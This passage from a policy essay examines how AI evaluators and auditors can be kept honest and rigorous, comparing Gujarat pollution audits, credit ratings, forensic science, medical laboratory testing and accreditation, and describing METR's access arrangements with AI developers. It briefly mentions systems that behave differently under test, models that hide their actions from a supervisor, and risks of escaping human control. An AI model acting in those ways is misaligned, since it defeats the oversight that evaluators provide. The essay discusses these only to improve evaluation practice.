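The customer-service agent from the earlier example scores 89 with an evaluator whose prompts include long, angry disputes, and 94 with another who uses short, civil prompts. Both evaluators believe in their methods. If a contract requires a score of at least 90, the vendor will hire the second evaluator, and so will other vendors with similar agents. The first evaluator then has to drop the disputes, lower the price or find other work.

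Lenient evaluators can gain market share even if clients don't know who is lenient. Suppose five evaluators each pass 30% of the systems they see in a year, another five pass 60%, and all ten start with the same number of clients. A client that passes stays with its evaluator, and a client that fails picks again at random from all ten. The lenient five's share of the market will climb from 50% to about 64%, without any client looking for an easy test or any evaluator distorting a result.

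### Five evaluators and one published report

A client can do better still by hiring several evaluators and publishing the report it likes. Suppose each of five evaluators would wrongly pass an unsafe system 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes it is

**1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67**

So a client allowed to try all five evaluators gets a pass 67% of the time, even though each one can truthfully advertise a 20% error rate.

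The share of certificates that are wrong depends on how often both safe and unsafe systems pass. Suppose a market has 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, and a single evaluation passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. With one evaluation each, 90 safe and 20 unsafe systems get certificates, so 18% of certificates are wrong. If every client can try up to five times until it passes, nearly all the safe systems and 67 of the unsafe ones get certificates, and 40% of certificates are wrong.

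The 67% figure is in one respect a worst case, because evaluators who share the same prompts and AI judge will tend to be wrong about the same systems, so a client gains little by trying more of them. But luck alone makes results differ. An agent that handles 89% of all possible prompts acceptably will score at least 90% on a random set of 200 about 38% of the time. Given five fresh sets, it will reach 90% on at least one about nine times in ten.

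A public register could remove most of this advantage. Each evaluator would enter the engagement before testing began and add the result afterwards, even if the client cancelled. In the example, a reader who looked up the system would find one pass and four failures. An unsafe system produces that record 41% of the time and a safe one about 0.05% of the time, a ratio of roughly 900 to 1.

The register reveals less about a client that stops at its first pass. One failure followed by one pass is not quite twice as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one, so it is only weak evidence. The register also can't stop a client from choosing an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, or from buying a trial run called a "readiness review". A workable rule would have to count every outside test of the same system, whatever the parties called it. In New York, auditors described clients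 who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. A register would at least have made those audits visible.

Some researchers want to address the problem through contracts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standardised terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Several of these researchers work for evaluators that would have to accept such terms. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Economists have already tried one such model on a large scale in another industry.

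### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, for which an auditor visits in three seasons and measures emissions into air and water. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. They could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

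Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. From this gap, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were often skipping measurements. With the regulator's help, the researchers set up a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

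The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges could never audit such plants themselves, so they had no clients to please.
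- In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, dividing it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, and averaging the results. Near the end of the second year, they also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect back-checks. This let them compare the auditors' reports directly with what the plants were releasing.

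| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Auditors often wrote down a number slightly under the limit, which would attract less attention than a very low one. The new system did not end this practice, as the 39% in the table shows, but it removed most of the false reports of compliance.

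Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year), and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Many of the people who had filed false reports could evidently measure pollution properly when the job paid them to.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

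Those plants had the most to fear from a truthful report. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but it issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. The size of the pollution effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to 0.14 or 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

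The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered on its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without doing better work, while one who is checked but still depends on plants for work can benefit from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee is too small can't afford to take the measurements.

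### What could be copied for AI

Legislators could copy random assignment and central payment fairly directly. Vendors of hiring software, for example, could pay into a fund, and a public agency could randomly assign each vendor an evaluator and pay the evaluator from the fund, at a fee based on what a proper study costs. This should work best where there are many vendors and a competent evaluator can learn a product in days. It suits frontier AI less well because there are only about five developers and few people able to assess them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client, as in financial audit.

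The back-checks are harder to copy because they were designed to catch invented numbers, not to test whether the measurements were valid. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same technology, and nobody doubted that the instruments measured pollution. If a second AI evaluator ran the customer-service agent through the same 200 prompts with the same AI judge, the score would be near 94 again, even if the judge was passing polite replies that leaked addresses.

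Accuracy pay could then do harm, because an evaluator who wrote harder prompts and had people mark the replies would disagree with the back-check and earn less. To catch pseudo-rigour, a back-check would need a better method than the original evaluation, such as sampling fresh prompts from real messages and having people mark the replies. That costs more, but a regulator would need it for only a fraction of evaluations.

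The effect on pollution would not automatically carry over either. Plants polluted less because they could lose their electricity supply if auditors reported honestly. New York's audit law has no penalty for a low impact ratio, so reforming the auditors alone might make reports more accurate without changing hiring.

### Ratings, implants and web seals

Reputation does not always keep an evaluator honest when the client pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid rating agencies to grade those securities. The agencies had long histories and a great deal to lose, but they gave high grades to mortgage-based products that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged such products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the teams' judgments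 predicted later downgrades, so the agency did not lack expertise. In another study they cite, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2008, the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront. An agency paid before the issuer knows its rating has less reason to please the issuer. AI evaluators could adopt this rule now, but a disappointed client could still hire a different evaluator next time.

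A client may also control what the assessor sees, as the case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body PIP had hired, certified the company's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and neither inspected PIP's business records nor had the implants tested. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. An AI vendor could similarly prepare one version of an agent for a scheduled test and run another for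 customers, and an evaluator would have to sample live replies to notice.

Voluntary certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, using independent data on which sites were safe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, and the difference persisted when he compared only complex commercial sites. He attributes this to TRUSTe's light checks on applicants and to the seal being worth most to sites that visitors have reason to distrust. An easily obtained AI safety certificate could attract untrustworthy vendors for the same reasons, and buyers would then do better to treat it as a mild warning.

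### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most closely watched evaluators of frontier AI already work without fees. METR, a nonprofit, tests how much advanced models can do on their own and assesses the risks. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for this work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but METR still needs access that only the developers can give.

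This dependence has affected how METR works. In a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies saw a draft as a courtesy but had no right to approve it. However, METR let participants drop out without a public announcement, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. A register of engagements would prevent such unannounced exits.

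In October 2026, Anthropic started giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it may require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

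These terms are better than the ones they replaced. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The review began under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers could know this only because the reviewers were able to say so publicly.

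OpenAI followed a month later, announcing agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What the company can redact | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Leading internal models and their raw reasoning | Non-public information the company supplied | METR, after showing companies a draft |
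| METR's review for Anthropic on older terms | The internal risk report only | Any part | Anthropic had a veto |
| METR staff at Anthropic since October 2026 | Employee-like access | Non-public information | METR, which may also disclose that redactions took place |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | An agreed scope for each | Confidential information | The assessors, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

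A company's right to redact an evaluation can limit outside scrutiny of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for both safety and business. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outside experts cannot assess without seeing it.

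METR did use its right to disclose the problem, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they can't tell from most AI certificates. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants evaluators to make the evidence public so that other researchers can work out good methods, which they can't do from an expert's private judgment.

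Secrecy can also weaken the analysis before publication. *total research transparency would be nice*, an insider's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes months when only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the pilot report. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations" came up.

### Whether deep access requires cooperation

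Some critics consider these arrangements too weak to count as oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor at will.

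METR's record is the best reply to this, because it has not simply agreed with Anthropic, as would have been easier for an evaluator that only wanted to keep its place at the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. At the time, METR expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

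Evaluators also have a practical reason to cooperate with developers. An evaluator who insisted on perfect independence today might learn very little about the most dangerous systems, because without a developer's consent it can test only what the public can use. METR has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without depending on their developers, but it could not examine those developers' unreleased models, training or internal incidents. Brundage and colleagues consider public information inadequate for meaningful assurance. They report that developers who give evaluators more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

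This argument defends METR's own work well, but it gives much less support to letting every AI vendor choose its own assessor. METR takes no fee, publishes criticism and discloses its conflicts. A firm that depends on fees from dozens of clients would face far more temptation under the same contract. Desai adds the case of an assessor that helped design the controls it is now examining. The White House accord does nothing to prevent this. The argument about access also doesn't apply to most of the market. Anyone evaluating a customer-service agent needs a test account and some real messages, and a buyer could make both a condition of the sale.

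If evaluators all insisted on the same minimum terms for independence and access, developers would find it harder to pick whichever one asks for least, even where access remains voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard covering both. California will set its own independence rules for the auditors it designates.

A law can also guarantee auditors access regardless of who chooses them. The Illinois law will require developers to give auditors the necessary materials, although developers will still pick and pay their auditors. Legislators could keep that requirement but have the state choose the auditor, with the developer paying through a fund like the one used in Gujarat.

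## How forensic science and medical laboratories came to demand validated methods

Random assignment and central payment can free auditors to report honestly, but an honest auditor can still use a method that doesn't work. US crime laboratories used such methods for decades. Many of their examiners were trained public employees who sincerely believed in their methods, and judges let them testify long before anyone had measured how often they were wrong. Medical laboratories have a related problem, and US law requires them to keep proving their accuracy by testing samples sent from outside the laboratory.

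### Authority before error rates

Police have compared fingerprints for more than a century. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* attributes trust in this evidence to the apparent uniqueness of people's prints, the claims of experienced examiners and long acceptance in court. None of these shows how often an examiner matches a smudged, partial print from a crime scene to the wrong person.

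Experience is a poor guide to whether a forensic method works, because examiners seldom learn the right answer in real cases. If an examiner makes a false match and the jury convicts, the conviction seems to confirm the match. Precedent is also a poor guide, since a judge who follows it adds no evidence that the method works. Yet the US Justice Department called fingerprinting "infallible" in 1984, and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. Both claims appear in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a critical review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

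DNA analysis exposed errors in other forensic methods. The first DNA methods were themselves unreliable, but after a New York court rejected DNA evidence in 1989, scientists developed better procedures and tested them. They could then check other methods against DNA. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to re-examine hairs that its scientists had matched under a microscope and found that 11% came from different people. By 2016, DNA tests had helped to exonerate 342 people, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony.

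Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of the whole field, which the National Academy of Sciences published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. According to Tulsi's *Rapidly Growing Forensic Laboratory System Could Use Overhaul*, the review concluded that no method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source with high certainty. The reviewers wanted a new national institute to set standards for certification and accreditation, as the National Academies' *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* explains, but Congress never created it.

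### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST's 2016 review separated two claims that expert witnesses often treated as one. A method has **foundational validity** if studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, with a measured level of accuracy that suits the intended use. It has **validity as applied** in a particular case if the examiner has shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, did so in that case, and claims no more than the studies support.

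For the customer-service agent, the first question is whether anyone has shown that this kind of test, marked by this kind of AI judge, finds the failures it should find. The second is whether this assessor can run the test properly and did so on the version customers use.

PCAST insisted that certification, accreditation, codes of ethics and even proficiency testing cannot substitute for evidence that a method works, and pointed out that pseudoscientific disciplines have these too. An accreditation body for AI auditors would therefore have to ask for the auditor's credentials and for studies of whether the audit method works.

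Some methods, such as simple DNA analysis, consist of defined steps that scientists can check one by one. Fingerprint comparison depends on judgment, so PCAST called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* explains that such a study treats the examiner's education, experience, technology and procedure as one unit. The same design would suit AI evaluations in which experts probe a system without a script.

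### Bite marks and fingerprints

Bite-mark examiners, mostly dentists, compare marks on skin with a suspect's teeth. A widely cited 1984 paper put the chance of two people's teeth matching on 12 measurements at less than one in six trillion. The calculation assumed, without evidence, that the measurements were unrelated. Under that model, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match among 344 sets of teeth was less than one in a million. Researchers who later compared 344 real sets found 32 such matches.

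Skin also stretches and distorts the mark. In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and decided whether each gave enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. They all agreed on only four. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used a machine to bite live pigs and asked examiners to match the bites to one of three sets of teeth or answer "none of these". When a bite came from a fourth set, certified examiners wrongly picked one of the three 17% of the time. In an earlier study with ten examiners, the average false-positive rate was 15.9%. PCAST found no properly designed black-box study of bite marks. It judged the method far from valid and advised against spending much on trying to make it valid.

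Fingerprint examiners did far better. PCAST found two suitable studies, both prompted by the criticism of the field.

| Study | False matches among definite answers on prints from different people | Rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33%, or 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4%, or 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade without 35 possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4%, or 1 in 73 |

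In the FBI study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers made the non-matching pairs realistic by searching a database of 58 million people's prints for close lookalikes. The Miami-Dade researchers did not do this, which should have made their test easier, but their error rate was much higher. They suspected that most of the errors were mistakes in filling out the form but could not be sure, and PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. An AI assessor who discards failed replies as "formatting problems" is also removing errors after seeing the results.

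PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound, because the true rate could plausibly be that high. This matters most in small studies. In one early pilot, examiners made no false matches in 14 definite answers. The upper bound *p* solves

**(1 − *p*)¹⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.19**

which means that a perfect score was compatible with an error rate of almost one in five. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, but with a substantial error rate that most jurors would not expect. Mock jurors had guessed one in 5.5 million.

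Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and the FBI's newer, larger database. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to pairs from different people, or about 0.3% of definite answers. One examiner made most of them, so the average doesn't describe the others well. Examiners identified only 62.6% of the true matches, because they called many pairs inconclusive or unusable. An AI judge could likewise keep its false alarms low by not scoring difficult replies, so a report should state how many it skipped.

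A forensic system can be unreliable even when its examiners are reliable. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a test in which examiners compared prints with candidates returned by database searches. They made no false matches and missed only two true ones when the search had returned the right candidate. But they judged 41% of the test prints to have no match although the source was in the database, so nearly all the misses must have come from searches that didn't return it. An AI judge validated on replies already known to be suspicious could likewise be part of an unreliable evaluation, because it can't detect failures that the test prompts never elicited.

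### Objections, and what courts did

Prosecutors and the FBI rejected much of PCAST's review. The National District Attorneys Association accused the council of intruding on the role of the courts, and the FBI objected that the review had overlooked published studies that met PCAST's own criteria. PCAST asked the Justice Department to identify those studies, and the department eventually replied that it had no additional studies to offer, according to the council's addendum (PCAST, 2017).

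The department also argued that a second examiner's check makes errors much rarer, because the two error rates multiply. At Miami-Dade's 4.2% rate, two independent examiners would make the same false match only once in about 570 comparisons. But if all the errors come from the hardest 5% of pairs, examiners get 84% of those wrong, and two of them will both be wrong on about 3.5% of all pairs (0.05 × 0.84²), so the second check achieves little. Later evidence is more favorable to the department's view, since Hicklin and colleagues found no false match that two examiners both made. The department was still wrong to multiply error rates instead of measuring how often two examiners make the same error. An AI assessor who adds a second language model as a judge would be wrong to do the same.

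Other critics think PCAST was too generous. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, argue that fingerprint comparison isn't yet foundationally valid because examiners share only a sequence of steps. Each examiner decides how many matching features are enough, so the published error rates describe an undefined mixture of personal methods. This standard seems too strict for juries, which can learn something from examiners' average performance. The objection is stronger when an assessor relies on an error rate that other people achieved with their own methods. If one team of expert testers finds 90% of an AI agent's faults, that is weak evidence of how many a different team would find.

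Research improved under pressure. PCAST had found too few suitable studies of firearms examiners, who match bullets and cartridge cases to guns. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* later reported on 173 examiners who made 8,640 comparisons. It estimated false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper limits of 1.42% and 1.57%. A NIST review published in 2023 found no adequate scientific foundation for bite-mark analysis. Written standards have had less effect than they could, because US laboratories don't have to follow them and, as Quigley-McBride and Blackall note, hardly anyone checks whether they do.

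Courts changed slowly. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, already required reliable methods, but many judges left doubts about how an expert had applied a method to the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) is an insider's account of the attempt to fix this. Daniel Capra, the rules committee's reporter since 1996, drafted a separate rule for forensic evidence using PCAST's criteria. The committee rejected it, partly because nobody had defined "forensic" and partly because members saw no reason to single out one kind of expert. A proposed ban on overstated conclusions also failed, with the Justice Department leading the opposition.

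The compromise took effect in December 2023. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method. Under an official note, judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts should not claim complete certainty when a method is subjective. It is unclear how much will change. DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* reports that several courts have applied the rule just as before, though DiCello Levitt, a trial law firm, may prefer that reading.

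Rule 702 applies when an AI auditor testifies as an expert in federal court, but it might not apply to an AI judge's score presented by an ordinary employee. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the rules leave a gap when non-experts testify about AI output. A proposed rule would have closed it by holding machine-generated evidence to the expert standard, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined in May to recommend it and planned further work. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now close to shelving the project.

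### Three questions about a medical test

Doctors distinguish between measuring something correctly, learning about a patient's health from the measurement, and helping the patient. The same distinctions apply to the customer-service agent.

| Term | Question about a blood test | Question about the agent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Does the laboratory measure the substance accurately and consistently? | Does the AI judge correctly mark which replies disclose another customer's data? |
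| Clinical validity | Does the result separate people who have the disease, or will get it, from those who won't? | Do agents that leak more in the test also leak more in service? |
| Clinical utility | Do patients do better when doctors use the test? | Do fewer customers come to harm when shops rely on the certificate? |

A test can detect a disease accurately and still not help patients. In the 1980s Japan began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, by measuring chemicals in their urine. The screening detected many tumours, but large studies in Quebec and Germany found that it didn't reduce deaths, apparently because many of the tumours would have disappeared without treatment. Japan ended the programme, which had led to unnecessary operations on healthy-looking babies. AI certification could similarly identify real faults without making customers safer, for instance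 if shops responded to a good score by removing human staff.

The main US law on medical laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), mostly concerns analytical validity, which is how accurately a test measures its target. Inspectors usually visit every two years and look at a sample of a laboratory's tests, often after patients have received results. They don't assess whether a test predicts disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses this for the tests it reviews, but it has long let most laboratories skip this review for tests they develop themselves. In 2025, a federal court struck down the FDA's attempt to change this.

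### How proficiency testing works

CLIA also requires proficiency testing for many common tests. An approved outside organisation sends the laboratory samples, typically five at a time, three times a year, and compares the laboratory's results with target values. A glucose result generally has to fall within 8% of the target. Four acceptable results out of five are usually enough to pass, but for blood typing all five must be right. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lose permission to perform the test.

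Staff must handle these test samples as they handle patients' samples. They may not send the test samples to another laboratory or compare answers with one before the deadline. Without these rules, a laboratory could give the test samples to its best technician, repeat each measurement ten times, and return to its normal practice the next day.

The scheme catches bad laboratories better than mediocre ones. A laboratory that gets each sample right only 80% of the time has a 74% chance of passing a five-sample round:

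**0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.74**

The laboratory would fail two of its first three rounds only about 17% of the time. The target value is also often the average result from laboratories using similar equipment. If a manufacturer's machines all read 10% too high, every laboratory that uses them can pass. To avoid the same problem, organisers of a proficiency test for AI evaluations would need cases whose answers they know without relying on an AI judge that the evaluators share.

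Forensic laboratories have proficiency tests too, but examiners usually know they are being tested. According to PCAST, the head of the leading US testing company told a federal commission that "easy tests are favored by the community". PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework instead. AI assessors would have just as much reason to prefer easy tests, so a test seller's income should not depend on pleasing them.

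### What inspectors missed at Theranos

The Californian company Theranos offered blood tests from a finger prick and began serving patients in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its laboratories held CLIA certificates. The company ran some tests on its own device, the Edison, and many others on conventional machines. According to John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, an inspector found only minor problems in December 2013 after being shown the laboratory with conventional machines but not the separate room that held the Edisons.

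Proficiency testing failed for a similar reason. Carreyrou reports that when employees ran proficiency samples on the Edisons, the results differed from those of the conventional machines. Managers told them to report only the conventional results, even though the company tested some patients' samples on Edisons. Tyler Shultz, an employee, described the practice to New York's laboratory regulators in 2014, and an official replied that it would be a form of cheating.

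Another former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to the federal agency that runs CLIA in September 2015. This time inspectors examined Theranos's internal records and found that staff had reported patients' results even when quality checks failed. In January 2016 the agency said the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. That finding involved a clotting test, used for people on blood thinners, that Theranos had run on a conventional machine. The company later voided all its Edison results from 2014 and 2015, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate.

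In PCAST's terms, the Edison lacked foundational validity, while the clotting test was an established method that the laboratory applied badly. A certificate had covered both. Inspectors found the faults only after insiders told them where to look, so staff at AI auditors need a safe way to report problems. An AI assessor could also copy the company's trick by having experts mark the proficiency cases and using a cheap AI judge for paying clients' cases. An inspector would have to compare the records for both sets of cases to catch this.

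### How far the comparison with AI holds

Forensic and medical researchers can usually test a method against a known right answer. The answer is rarely known in casework, but researchers can collect prints from known fingers or prepare blood with a known amount of glucose. AI researchers can do the same for ordinary failures. They can write replies that contain another customer's address and count how many the judge misses, and they can plant faults in a whole system to test its auditors.

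Validation is much harder for feared harms with no observed cases, because nobody can count how often a test correctly predicted that a model would help cause a catastrophe. Researchers can build a model that hides its actions from a supervisor and check whether a test detects it. But they can't know whether a model that learned to hide its actions by itself would look similar, so a successful check is only weak evidence that the test would detect such a model. Similarly, skill at analyzing bite marks in wax is weak evidence of skill at analyzing bite marks on skin. Researchers can still validate narrower claims, such as whether a model helps novices complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of building a weapon.

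AI systems also change faster than the work of fingerprint examiners. An examiner's task is much the same from year to year, so a study that takes years to complete can still be useful when it appears. The FBI's two large fingerprint studies came out 14 years apart. Even a two-year study of an AI judge might describe a model that no one uses any more. A more practical approach would be to validate a method on several systems, measure how much its accuracy varies, and run a shorter check after each important change. Medicine and forensics already do some of this. A laboratory that modifies an FDA-cleared test must establish its accuracy again before reporting results to patients. Hicklin and colleagues tested examiners again partly because a larger database contains more similar prints from different people, and they found no increase in false matches.

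Rejecting a test also has different consequences in court and in AI regulation. When a judge excludes bite-mark evidence, the prosecution must prove guilt some other way, and the defendant goes free if it can't. AI law often has no such default. If a regulator rejects every available test for a dangerous capability, someone must still decide whether the developer may release the model. People who want early audits can fairly argue that some evidence is better than none for that decision.

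PCAST accepted that police may use exploratory methods to find a suspect, but demanded validated ones to convict. By the same reasoning, a developer could use an unvalidated test to look for faults in a model, and a regulator could treat an alarming result as a reason to investigate, but a reassuring result would not be enough to certify the model as safe.

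## Accrediting, licensing and registering AI auditors

Regulators can also control who sells audits. They can require accreditation from a body that has watched the auditor work, license only people they have found qualified, or make every auditor join a public register. Accreditation and licensing require judging the auditor's competence, while registration may require little more than a form and a fee. All three can keep out some unsuitable sellers. But they mostly concern the auditor's staff, independence and record-keeping, and an auditor can often satisfy them without showing that its tests work.

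### What an accreditation body examines

Accreditation bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their assessors read an applicant's procedures, interview its staff and watch some of them work. They then accredit the organisation for a written list of activities, called its scope, and reassess it at least every five years, with checks in between. A laboratory accredited to test the electrical safety of routers could also sell AI evaluations, and only a buyer who looked up its scope would notice that the accreditation didn't cover them.

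The standard an applicant has to meet depends on the kind of work it does. The customer-service agent that scored 94 on 200 prompts could come before any of these organisations:

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | What it could do for the agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certify that the vendor manages its AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify that the agent itself meets a list of requirements |
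| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Have experts probe the agent and judge what they find |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run the 200 prompts and report the score |
| Certifier of people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Examine the individuals who do the testing |

The accreditation body may itself have competitors. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete for customers. In the United States, several bodies offer accreditation for the same work, so an auditor that expects one to be strict can apply to another.

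### ISO/IEC 17025 and unvalidated methods

ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to what the critics of forensic science asked for. A laboratory must validate methods it developed itself, other non-standard methods, and standard methods it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. The validation must be as extensive as the application needs. The laboratory must record its requirements for the method, how it checked performance, what it found, and why the method is fit for its intended use. It must validate the method again after any change that affects the original validation.

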